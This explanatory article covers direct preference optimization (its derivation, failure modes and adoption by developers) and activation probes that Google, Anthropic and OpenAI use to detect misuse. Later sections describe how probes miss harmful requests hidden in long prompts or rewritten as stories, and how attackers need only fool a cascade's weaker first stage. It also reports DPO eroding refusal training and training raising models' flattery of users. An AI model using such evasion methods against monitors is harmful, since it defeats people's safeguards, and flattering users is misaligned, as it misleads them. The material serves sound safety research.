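KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers the model writes, where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two models agree. The developer chooses β (beta), a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

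The second step is to find the best possible model for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula from earlier work:

πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, πᵣ, multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference gives each a 50% chance. The best model gives the better answer 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1.

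Substituting this formula into the RLHF objective shows why no model can do better. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, πᵣ). The first term doesn't depend on the model in training, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals πᵣ.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, far too many to add up. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach the best model by trial and error.

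The third step turns the formula around to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(πᵣ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function therefore corresponds to a best model, and anyone who has that model can recover the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. This explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The last step brings in the raters, through the same formula that links scores to choices when a developer trains a reward model. It is known as the Bradley-Terry model, and for two answers, y₁ and y₂, it gives:

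P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term, β log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction. This removes the sum that nobody could compute and leaves probabilities that a language model can easily calculate.

To train the model, the developer puts π in place of πᵣ and adjusts its weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If y₁ is the chosen answer and y₂ the rejected one, the loss for the pair is:

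loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]

### A worked example

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so long answers have large negative values. Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected answer −48. The table shows the loss before training and after two possible training runs.

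| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Scaled margin, m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | −45 | −48 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Trained, chosen answer more likely | −42 | −50 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Trained, both answers less likely | −47 | −60 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

In the first run, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 3, which makes the answer about 20 times as likely as before. The rejected answer's log-probability falls by 2. The difference between these changes is 5, and multiplying by β gives a scaled margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the model now implies a 62% chance that a rater would prefer the chosen answer. The loss, −log σ(0.5), is about 0.474.

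Before training, the loss is 0.693 even though the reference model already gives the chosen answer a higher probability, because the loss depends only on changes from the reference. The changes for the chosen and rejected answers both start at zero, so the implied chance that the chosen answer is preferred is 50%, and −log 0.5 is 0.693.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with the update weighted by σ(−m). This weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.38 when the margin reaches 0.5, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. The weighting seems to matter. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without it, and the resulting model, asked to summarise a Reddit post, repeated the word "when" over and over.

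### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The last row of the table shows a known weakness of DPO, which is that the loss falls whenever the gap between the answers widens, even if the chosen answer becomes less likely. Here the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen from −45 to −47, making it about a seventh as likely as before. The rejected answer's has fallen by 12, which doubles the margin and gives the lowest loss of the three rows.

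This happens often in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured it in a small model with 410 million parameters. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90 and that of rejected answers fell by 26.35. Although the training was going well by DPO's own measure, a fall of 11.90 makes an answer nearly 150,000 times less likely.

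The lost probability has to go to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and distinguish harmless cases from dangerous ones. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants with the same meaning, such as "yes". When they taught the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the words that gained probability included "Yes", which has the opposite meaning.

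The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, such as two refusals with different wording. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal then lowers the probability of the chosen one too. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the damage, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer.

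The usual training procedure causes some of the fall. *From r to Q* (2024), by members of the DPO team, points out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so it already gives those answers high probability. Any move away from the reference model must, on average, lower the log-probability of the answers it tends to write. The paper acknowledges that this shifts probability towards answers outside the training data and could cause overfitting.

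Researchers have proposed many fixes. Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push against a rejected answer once it is already very unlikely. In their small model, this turned the fall of 11.90 into a rise of between 1.17 and 1.30, but also reduced the margin. Cal-DPO, an earlier variant, did nearly as well in the same test. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that the problem's exact practical impact is not well known.

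### Where the derivation can fail

The second step assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities over answers. Real models can't, because they have far fewer weights than there are possible answers, and changing a weight affects many answers at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO and RLHF can then lead to different models.

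One published example has three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has only one adjustable number, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. If nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C, DPO raises the number to fit those comparisons. This makes B, the best answer, less likely and leaves the average reward lower than before training. RLHF would not lower the average reward here, because it would use B's high score. The example is artificial, but it shows that the outcome of DPO can depend on which answers the developer happened to compare, even when every rater's judgment is sound.

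The fourth step assumes that raters behave as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Suppose they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under that model, they must then prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though the raters' ranking is consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger model can't remove this kind of error. This is not a reason to prefer RLHF, since a reward model that gives each answer a single score has the same limitation.

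### What DPO removes and what it gives up

DPO removes three parts of the RLHF pipeline:

- **The reward model.** The developer no longer has to train a second model and run it to score answers.
- **Sampling during training.** Sharma, in *The Post-Training Frontier*, a set of lecture slides by one of DPO's inventors, lists the slow sampling of new answers among the difficulties of RLHF. DPO only needs the probabilities of answers that already exist.
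- **The reinforcement learning loop.** The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually needs an extra component that estimates future reward, and its results can be sensitive to the settings.

DPO still needs the reference model, but that model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

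These savings mattered most to groups with little computing power or engineering staff. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open software, and that most open "aligned" models had only been through supervised fine-tuning. A frontier lab with a working RLHF system had less to gain, although trying DPO would have required few resources.

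Unlike RLHF, DPO doesn't train on fresh samples from the current model. As training changes the model, it may start to make mistakes that don't appear in the stored pairs. RLHF can catch these because the reward model scores the model's current answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that methods using fresh samples generally reached much higher peak performance than methods using a fixed dataset. Models trained on fixed data were better at telling good answers from bad ones but wrote worse answers.

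One advantage of a fixed dataset is that it can include answers from another model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO doesn't depend on how the answers were produced. Online versions of DPO instead collect preferences during training between new answers written by the current model, which brings back some of the work that DPO was meant to avoid.

DPO also leaves the developer without a separate reward model to filter training data or pick the best of several answers. The trained model can substitute for one, since its log-probabilities and the reference model's together define a reward. But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that this reward depends more on an answer's exact wording than a separate reward model's does. They trained both kinds on the same data, using six models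 with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The separate reward models were generally better at judging paraphrased or translated answers, while the substitutes did as well or better on mathematics and code.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with RLHF using PPO.

| Task | Model | Main result |
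|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews in a positive tone | GPT-2 Large, about 0.8 billion parameters | More reward than PPO at every level of drift from the reference |
| Summarising Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion | Beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO |
| Answering users' requests | Pythia, 2.8 billion | As good as or better than the best of 128 sampled answers |

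The film review task was the most controlled because a sentiment classifier replaced human raters, so the researchers knew the true reward. DPO did better than PPO even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly instead of a learned reward model.

GPT-4 judged the summaries. When human raters compared DPO and PPO directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when it asked just for the one that better covered the important points. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's judgments closer to those of people. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

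The comparison with RLHF is weakest on the dialogue task, which used Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations. The researchers tried a publicly available model trained with PPO but could not get it to do better than the base model. They used the best of 128 answers, as scored by a reward model, as a rough stand-in for PPO.

These results justified trying DPO but did not show that it would work in a frontier model. GPT-3, released three years earlier, was almost 30 times as large as the biggest model in the experiments. Rafailov and colleagues left it to future work to test DPO on much larger models and to study how well it generalises to unfamiliar prompts compared with a separate reward model.

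## Which developers adopted direct preference optimization and which dropped it

Developers of open models adopted DPO within six months of its publication in May 2023, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. OpenAI and Google have let customers fine-tune their models with it, but neither appears to have said that it uses DPO to train the models it releases. Since early 2025, most leading developers that publish their training methods have left DPO out.

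### The first adopters

Every developer in this table releases its models' weights. The dates are those of the model or its technical report.

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after the DPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Hugging Face | October 2023 | 5 |
| Tülu 2 | Ai2 and the University of Washington | November 2023 | 6 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 13 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | July 2024 | 14 |
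| Tülu 3 | Ai2 | November 2024 | 18 |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | November 2025 | 30 |
| Ministral 3 (online DPO) | Mistral | January 2026 | 32 |

DPO took five months to reach its first deployed model and 14 months to reach Llama 3, the clearest case of a frontier lab using it. Ai2 kept DPO as a standard step in its models for two years.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 had scored the answers, so the project needed no human raters. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a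 conversation test graded by GPT-4. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times the size and trained with RLHF, scored 6.86.

The delay before Zephyr came partly from the need for what Lambert calls "surprisingly low learning rates". The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0000005 for DPO. A team that reused their supervised fine-tuning rate would have taken steps 40 times as large. They also found that the model learned nothing from DPO if they skipped supervised fine-tuning. Neither problem came from a boundary between organisations, and others could copy a working recipe once somebody had published one.

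Within weeks of Zephyr's release, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied its settings for direct preference optimization to Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They were surprised that training stayed stable. The largest run took about a week on a 512-core cluster of Google's AI chips. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. The smallest model's rate of toxic output on a standard test fell from 7.0% to 0.5%. But the largest model's score on answering questions in several languages dropped from 53.6 to 35.8, which pulled its average over seven tests slightly below its starting level.

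### Llama 3

An early forum post, *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*, opened a prediction market on whether a frontier lab would adopt DPO before 2025. Meta did so with Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Llama 2, released two months after the DPO paper, used PPO, so Meta switched in its next generation of models. The 14-month delay after the paper may mostly reflect the time between generations.

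*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta:

1. collected new preference judgments on answers from its latest models;
2. trained a reward model on all the preference data it had so far;
3. sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which is known as rejection sampling;
4. fine-tuned the model on those answers, along with other data;
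5. applied DPO, mainly to the newest preference pairs.

Meta replaced reinforcement learning with DPO but kept a reward model, which DPO does not require, to choose training data. Using the newest preference pairs eased DPO's problem with stale data, because the answers came from models close to the one being trained.

Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions. It still had to make two changes to DPO. Every answer contains the same formatting tokens, such as the one that marks its end, so DPO trained the model to make those tokens both more and less likely. Some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, so Meta left these tokens out of the loss. It also added a term that directly rewards the chosen answer, to stop its probability from falling.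 With these changes, Meta used a learning rate 20 times as high as Zephyr's, so DPO does not always need a very low rate.

### What the closed labs have said

OpenAI gave a rare description of its post-training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after it withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI wrote that it fine-tunes a base model on ideal answers, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. The description doesn't mention DPO, but it is a short summary of how OpenAI updated one product, so the company may have used DPO in other models or in steps it left out.

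Anthropic's accounts of Claude's training, including the one by Kutasov and colleagues, likewise describe supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have said publicly whether it used DPO to train any released Claude or Gemini model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarises the closed recipes of 2024 as many stages of RLHF. Lambert also writes that many people in "top labs" benefited immensely from DPO, but he names no lab or model. His remark suggests that some closed labs tried DPO, but it isn't enough to show that they adopted it.

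The preference-tuning services that developers sell are better documented. In December 2024, 19 months after the DPO paper, OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* introduced Preference Fine-Tuning, which lets customers adapt a model with DPO. It was first available for one version each of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers* reports that Rogo AI, which builds assistants for financial analysts, used it to improve accuracy by over 5%. Google later announced a similar service in *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*. A code example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash.

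These services count as adoption by the customers rather than the labs. But both labs clearly know the method well, so if they leave it out of their main recipes, it isn't because they are unaware of the academic work.

OpenAI is closing its whole self-serve fine-tuning platform, including DPO. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and that remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Because the closure is not specific to DPO, it is weak evidence of the company's opinion of the method.

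### SLiC-HF, Google's own version

Google had a method of the same kind at the same time. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published theirs in May 2023, the same month as DPO, and Lambert credits it as technically the first modern method of this type. They too wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of PPO. With y₁ as the chosen answer and y₂ as the rejected one, their loss is:

loss = max(0, δ − log P(y₁|x) + log P(y₂|x)) − λ log P(y*|x)

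The first part of the loss falls to zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed margin, δ, so training stops pushing them apart. DPO has no such stopping point. The second part rewards a known good answer, y*, with a weight of λ. This keeps the model near its starting point without needing a reference model, so it saves even more memory than DPO does.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. In 66% of comparisons, raters preferred summaries from their 770-million-parameter model to those from an earlier RLHF model with 6 billion parameters. The new model's summaries were somewhat longer, at 37 words against 33, and the two models did about equally well when their summaries were of similar length.

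That result came from a version in which the model wrote eight summaries of each post and a separate 11-billion-parameter model ranked them. A simpler version trained directly on the stored human preferences, as DPO does, but its summaries kept getting longer during training, and the team had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. A small group looking for an easy replacement for RLHF would have had to choose between an unstable method and one that needed a second model 14 times the size of the first.

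Lambert writes that SLiC-HF did not catch on "due to a combination of factors" and doesn't try to separate them. The extra model probably contributed, and so did the narrow test, since Rafailov and colleagues had shown DPO working on dialogue as well as summaries. Google may have used SLiC-HF in its own models without announcing it. But when it began offering preference tuning to customers, it chose Stanford's DPO over SLiC-HF, which its own researchers had published.

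### Disappearance from the leading recipes

In the Interconnects conversation of June 2026, Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from the leading training recipes with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Olmo 3 still used it, but "basically everyone else does away with it" and incorporates preferences through the reinforcement learning reward.

The six 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers summarise fit this description. MiMo Flash v2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra merge specialist models into one. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 go from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines several reinforcement learning runs. None of the summaries includes a DPO stage, but they are very brief, and MiMo's specialists came from what Lambert and Timbers call older-style recipes, which could contain steps that the summary leaves out. The change began slightly before R1,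 at least at DeepSeek, whose V3 model of December 2024 went straight from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

*Ministral 3* (2026) is an exception. Mistral trained these models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with supervised fine-tuning and then online DPO, in which a reward model ranks newly generated answers. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than ordinary DPO and helped prevent answers that never end. DPO has largely disappeared from the published recipes for the largest reasoning models, but developers still use it for small ones, sometimes in a form closer to RLHF.

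Few developers are known to have dropped DPO. The best candidate is NVIDIA, which used it in Nemotron-4 340B and, according to Lambert, in its smaller Nemotron models. But Lambert only guesses that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra without it. The closed labs may never have adopted DPO, so they can't be counted as having dropped it.

#### Why it lost ground

DPO appealed to developers mainly because it spared them from building a reinforcement learning system. Reasoning models need such a system anyway for mathematics and code, and once a lab has one, adding a reward for human preferences takes little extra work. Lambert expects investment in reasoning to make reinforcement learning more robust and to secure its advantage over DPO.

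Lambert also hypothesizes that DPO's usefulness depends on where a lab gets its fine-tuning data. Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 largely on answers from other developers' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek. Such text differs a good deal from what the base model would write, and DPO helps to fix the resulting flaws. A lab that generates its fine-tuning data with its own models would have fewer of these flaws, so DPO would help less. This is plausible, but Lambert offers no experiment that tests it.

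Reinforcement learning may also produce better models than DPO. Lambert cites several comparisons from 2024, including one by Ivison and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, and concludes that DPO came out "a hair behind". DPO did better in some other tests from that period, such as Meta's trials for Llama 3. Among open models with 70 billion parameters in late 2023, the PPO-trained Xwin-LM won 95.8% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and the DPO-trained Tülu 2 won 95.1%, although the two models differed in more than the training algorithm.

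*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) gives a small example of how DPO can fail. A model can choose among three answers, A, B and C. The reference model never gives C, and the preference data only show that A is better than B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, however the remaining probability is divided between A and C. Training can therefore end with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C, which nobody rated. PPO would train the model to always give A, because its penalty for drifting from the reference model becomes infinite if the model ever gives C. Real language models don't assign any answer a probability of exactly zero, so the example exaggerates the danger, but the fall in the probability of chosen answers during DPO training is a milder form of the same problem.

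These studies are dated because they used models from 2023 and 2024, and DeepSeek, for example, has since moved to a different reinforcement learning algorithm. A small deficit in 2024 also can't explain why developers dropped DPO when they did, because they knew about it while they were still adopting DPO. Timbers suspects that some of the change reflects "what's in fashion" rather than careful experiments. He points out that RLHF has also gone out of fashion, yet NVIDIA reported large gains from an RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super.

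### Taking preference research into Olmo 3

Scott Geng, a researcher at Ai2 and the University of Washington, worked on both the research into preference data and the model that used it. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes what happened between the research and the model.

Ai2 had trained Tülu 3 with an expensive method in which 22 models, some of them very strong, answered each prompt and GPT-4o picked the better answers. Geng and colleagues asked whether the answers had to be good at all. They took a version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, which scored 76.0% on a test of school mathematics, and trained it on answers from two weaker models, which scored 75.7% and 44.4%.

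| Training | Student's score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the 75.7% model's answers | 70.3% | −5.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the 44.4% model's answers | 46.4% | −29.6 |
| DPO, preferring the 75.7% model's answers to the 44.4% model's | 81.5% | +5.5 |

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that imitating either of two models made a student model worse, but learning the difference between them made it better than both. Its hypothesis is that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of the better one. The researchers then replaced 22 models with two small ones of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced GPT-4o's judgments with a rule that the larger model's answer always wins. The paper reports that this approach also works for state-of-the-art post-training.

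The paper appeared in July 2025, and Olmo 3 used the method about four months later. Geng is a co-author of *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so the method came to the training team with its inventor. Other developers could probably have found the method without Geng, since Hugging Face independently arrived at the same pairing for SmolLM3, taking chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

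Even with the inventor on the team, the method needed work. The final Olmo 3 data combined these pairs with others that a GPT model had judged, and the team deliberately added weak models to the judged pool and took the worst answer as the rejected one. Geng and Lambert describe several problems that the research had not prepared them for:

- **Names.** Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The likely cause is that much of the training text came from other developers' models.
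- **Length.** Models did better on tests for made-up facts but seemed, to the people using them, to make up more. Geng and Lambert trace this to length bias, the tendency of preference data to favour longer answers.
- **Order of stages.** One fine-tuned model, B, scored higher than another, A. After DPO, the model that had started from A was much better than the one that had started from B.
- **Scale.** Faults in the training software that small experiments had never triggered appeared in the large runs.

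The third problem best illustrates the gap between research and practice. Preference tuning starts from a fixed model in a research paper, but in a real project one group improves the fine-tuning while another works on DPO. Having the first group hand over its best model, the obvious way to divide the work, would have been the wrong choice here. The groups could only learn this by running DPO from both starting points, which takes time and computing power and requires them to plan together. Any lab faces this difficulty, whether it invented the method or read about it, and it is presumably greater at a frontier lab with more stages and larger teams.

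### An alignment success or a cheaper optimiser

DPO can be considered a success for academic alignment research. It has the same goal as RLHF, which began as a safety technique, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes its purpose as "human preference alignment". Ivison and colleagues saw toxic output fall after they applied it. Lambert thinks its greatest effect was to make post-training experiments easier and cheaper. Many people outside the frontier labs could study preference training, including its failures, for the first time.

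The other reading is that DPO is a more efficient way to optimise a model, which companies would have wanted regardless of their views on alignment. Tunstall and colleagues state that they considered only helpfulness, not safety. Meta preferred DPO to PPO because it used less computation and gave better test results. Geng and colleagues used mathematics scores to demonstrate delta learning.

DPO can also make a model less aligned if the training data encourage the wrong behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 agreed with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on delta learning pairs, which were so effective for mathematics, produced more of this flattery than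 training only on GPT-judged pairs. Reinforcement learning can also make a model flatter users. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update came partly from a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In both cases the training signal probably mattered more than the algorithm.

The second reading explains the history better. Developers adopted DPO when it was the cheapest way to train on preferences, and many of the largest stopped mentioning it once they had built reinforcement learning systems for other purposes. DPO's five-month lag is good evidence that a university method can spread quickly when it saves developers money. It is much weaker evidence about methods that make a model safer but slower or more expensive to run.

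## Other academic methods that labs have adopted or left aside

Google DeepMind has tested two academic methods that work on a model's internal states. Activation probes read these states to detect misuse, and Google now uses them to protect Gemini. Steering vectors change the states to alter the model's behaviour, and the project that tried them on Gemini ended when plain prompting gave better results. Since the same company tested both, the different outcomes probably reflect the methods and their purposes. There is little public evidence that frontier labs have used two other academic ideas, machine unlearning and assistance games.

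### Activation probes

Alain and Bengio, at the University of Montreal, introduced linear probes in October 2016 as a diagnostic tool. To find out what information a layer of a neural network contained, they trained a simple classifier on that layer's activations (its internal states) and checked how well it predicted the right label.

The same tool can check whether a user is asking a language model for something dangerous. For a prompt of *n* tokens, a linear probe computes:

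score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n* + *b*

Each *x* lists the activations for one token at a chosen layer, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The product *w*·*x* multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results, and *b* is a constant. The function σ, which also appears in DPO's loss, turns the score into a probability. The developer trains only *w* and *b*, using prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then picks a threshold above which the system intervenes.

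A probe needs little extra compute because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic data to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. On real-world data, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same job, with roughly a millionth of the compute.

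Anthropic had a practical reason to be interested, since its first constitutional classifiers used a lot of extra computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The better probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. When a probe screened every prompt and passed only the suspicious ones to a full-sized classifier, the computation required fell more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy.

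The attack prompts in these tests came from people who were trying to get past other classifiers and knew nothing about the probes. The tests did not cover the hardest case, an attacker who does know about them. That attacker would only have to fool the weaker first stage, because prompts that the probe lets through never reach the stronger classifier.

### Long prompts and the redesigned probe

A probe that averages over all tokens can miss a short request inside a long document. Suppose each token of a 50-token request for help with a cyberattack scores 10, and ordinary tokens score −1. The request averages 10 on its own, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages −0.9994, compared with −1 without it.

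Anthropic's team had noticed this weakness and tried to fix it by scoring each token separately, keeping a running average in which the newest token counted for half, and using the highest value the average reached.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested both versions at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The subject is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. They made the long prompts, of up to about a million tokens, by placing requests before, after or among whole code repositories.

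| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
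| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines nine kinds of mistake, some of which aren't in the table. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and a company must avoid blocking many ordinary users.

The running average caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts, because a million tokens give many chances for a few to score high by accident. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did well on short prompts but missed most of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory.

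Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. In the version they selected, a small neural network processes each token's activations. The probe then gives the token a value, *v*, for how strongly it suggests an attack, and a weight, *a*, for how much it should count. It takes the weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

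score = the maximum, over all runs of ten tokens, of (sum of *a* × *v*) / (sum of *a*)

Taking the highest average over a sliding window of ten tokens lets a short harmful request raise the score however much harmless text surrounds it, and the averaging makes a false alarm less likely. The idea came from McKenzie and colleagues, so in this case a published paper was enough for a lab to adopt an outside idea.

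The redesigned probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted Gemini model, and its error was only slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The best results came from combining the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to the large model. In one setting, the cascade consulted Flash on 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. In another comparison, a cascade that beat Flash cost about a fiftieth as much. The error bars are wide, though, and many of these differences could be due to chance.

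Both detectors are fairly easy to fool. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attack requests as stories, the redesigned probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Probes in deployed models

The findings informed Google's use of probes against cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. A separate team, credited in the paper's acknowledgments, added probes to the live product. The paper describes the research as having "informed" that work, so the deployed probe may differ from the one in the table, but this is still strong evidence of adoption.

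Anthropic's tests of probes as a low-compute defence appeared in 2025, and Google had probes in Gemini by January 2026. Counting from 2016 gives a lag of more than nine years, but that is misleading because Alain and Bengio proposed probes that year as a way of studying networks, and Google had no chatbot to protect at the time.

OpenAI followed later that year. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes new "activation classifiers" that monitor two of the models, Sol and Terra, and can intervene in sensitive areas. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists them among the improvements that strengthened the company's defences against cyber abuse. OpenAI gives no formula for them, but a classifier that reads activations is effectively an activation probe.

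Anthropic's best-documented use of probes is a trial on live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to screen every exchange and sent suspicious ones to a second stage that combined a probe with a separate classifier. Adding probes cut the computation the two-stage system needed to one-eighth. In a shadow deployment, which runs on real traffic without affecting users, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its original classifiers. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking systems in this line of work, and none found a single technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions from the final version. These results partly fill the gap left by the 2025 tests, although a shadow deployment alone doesn't count as adoption.

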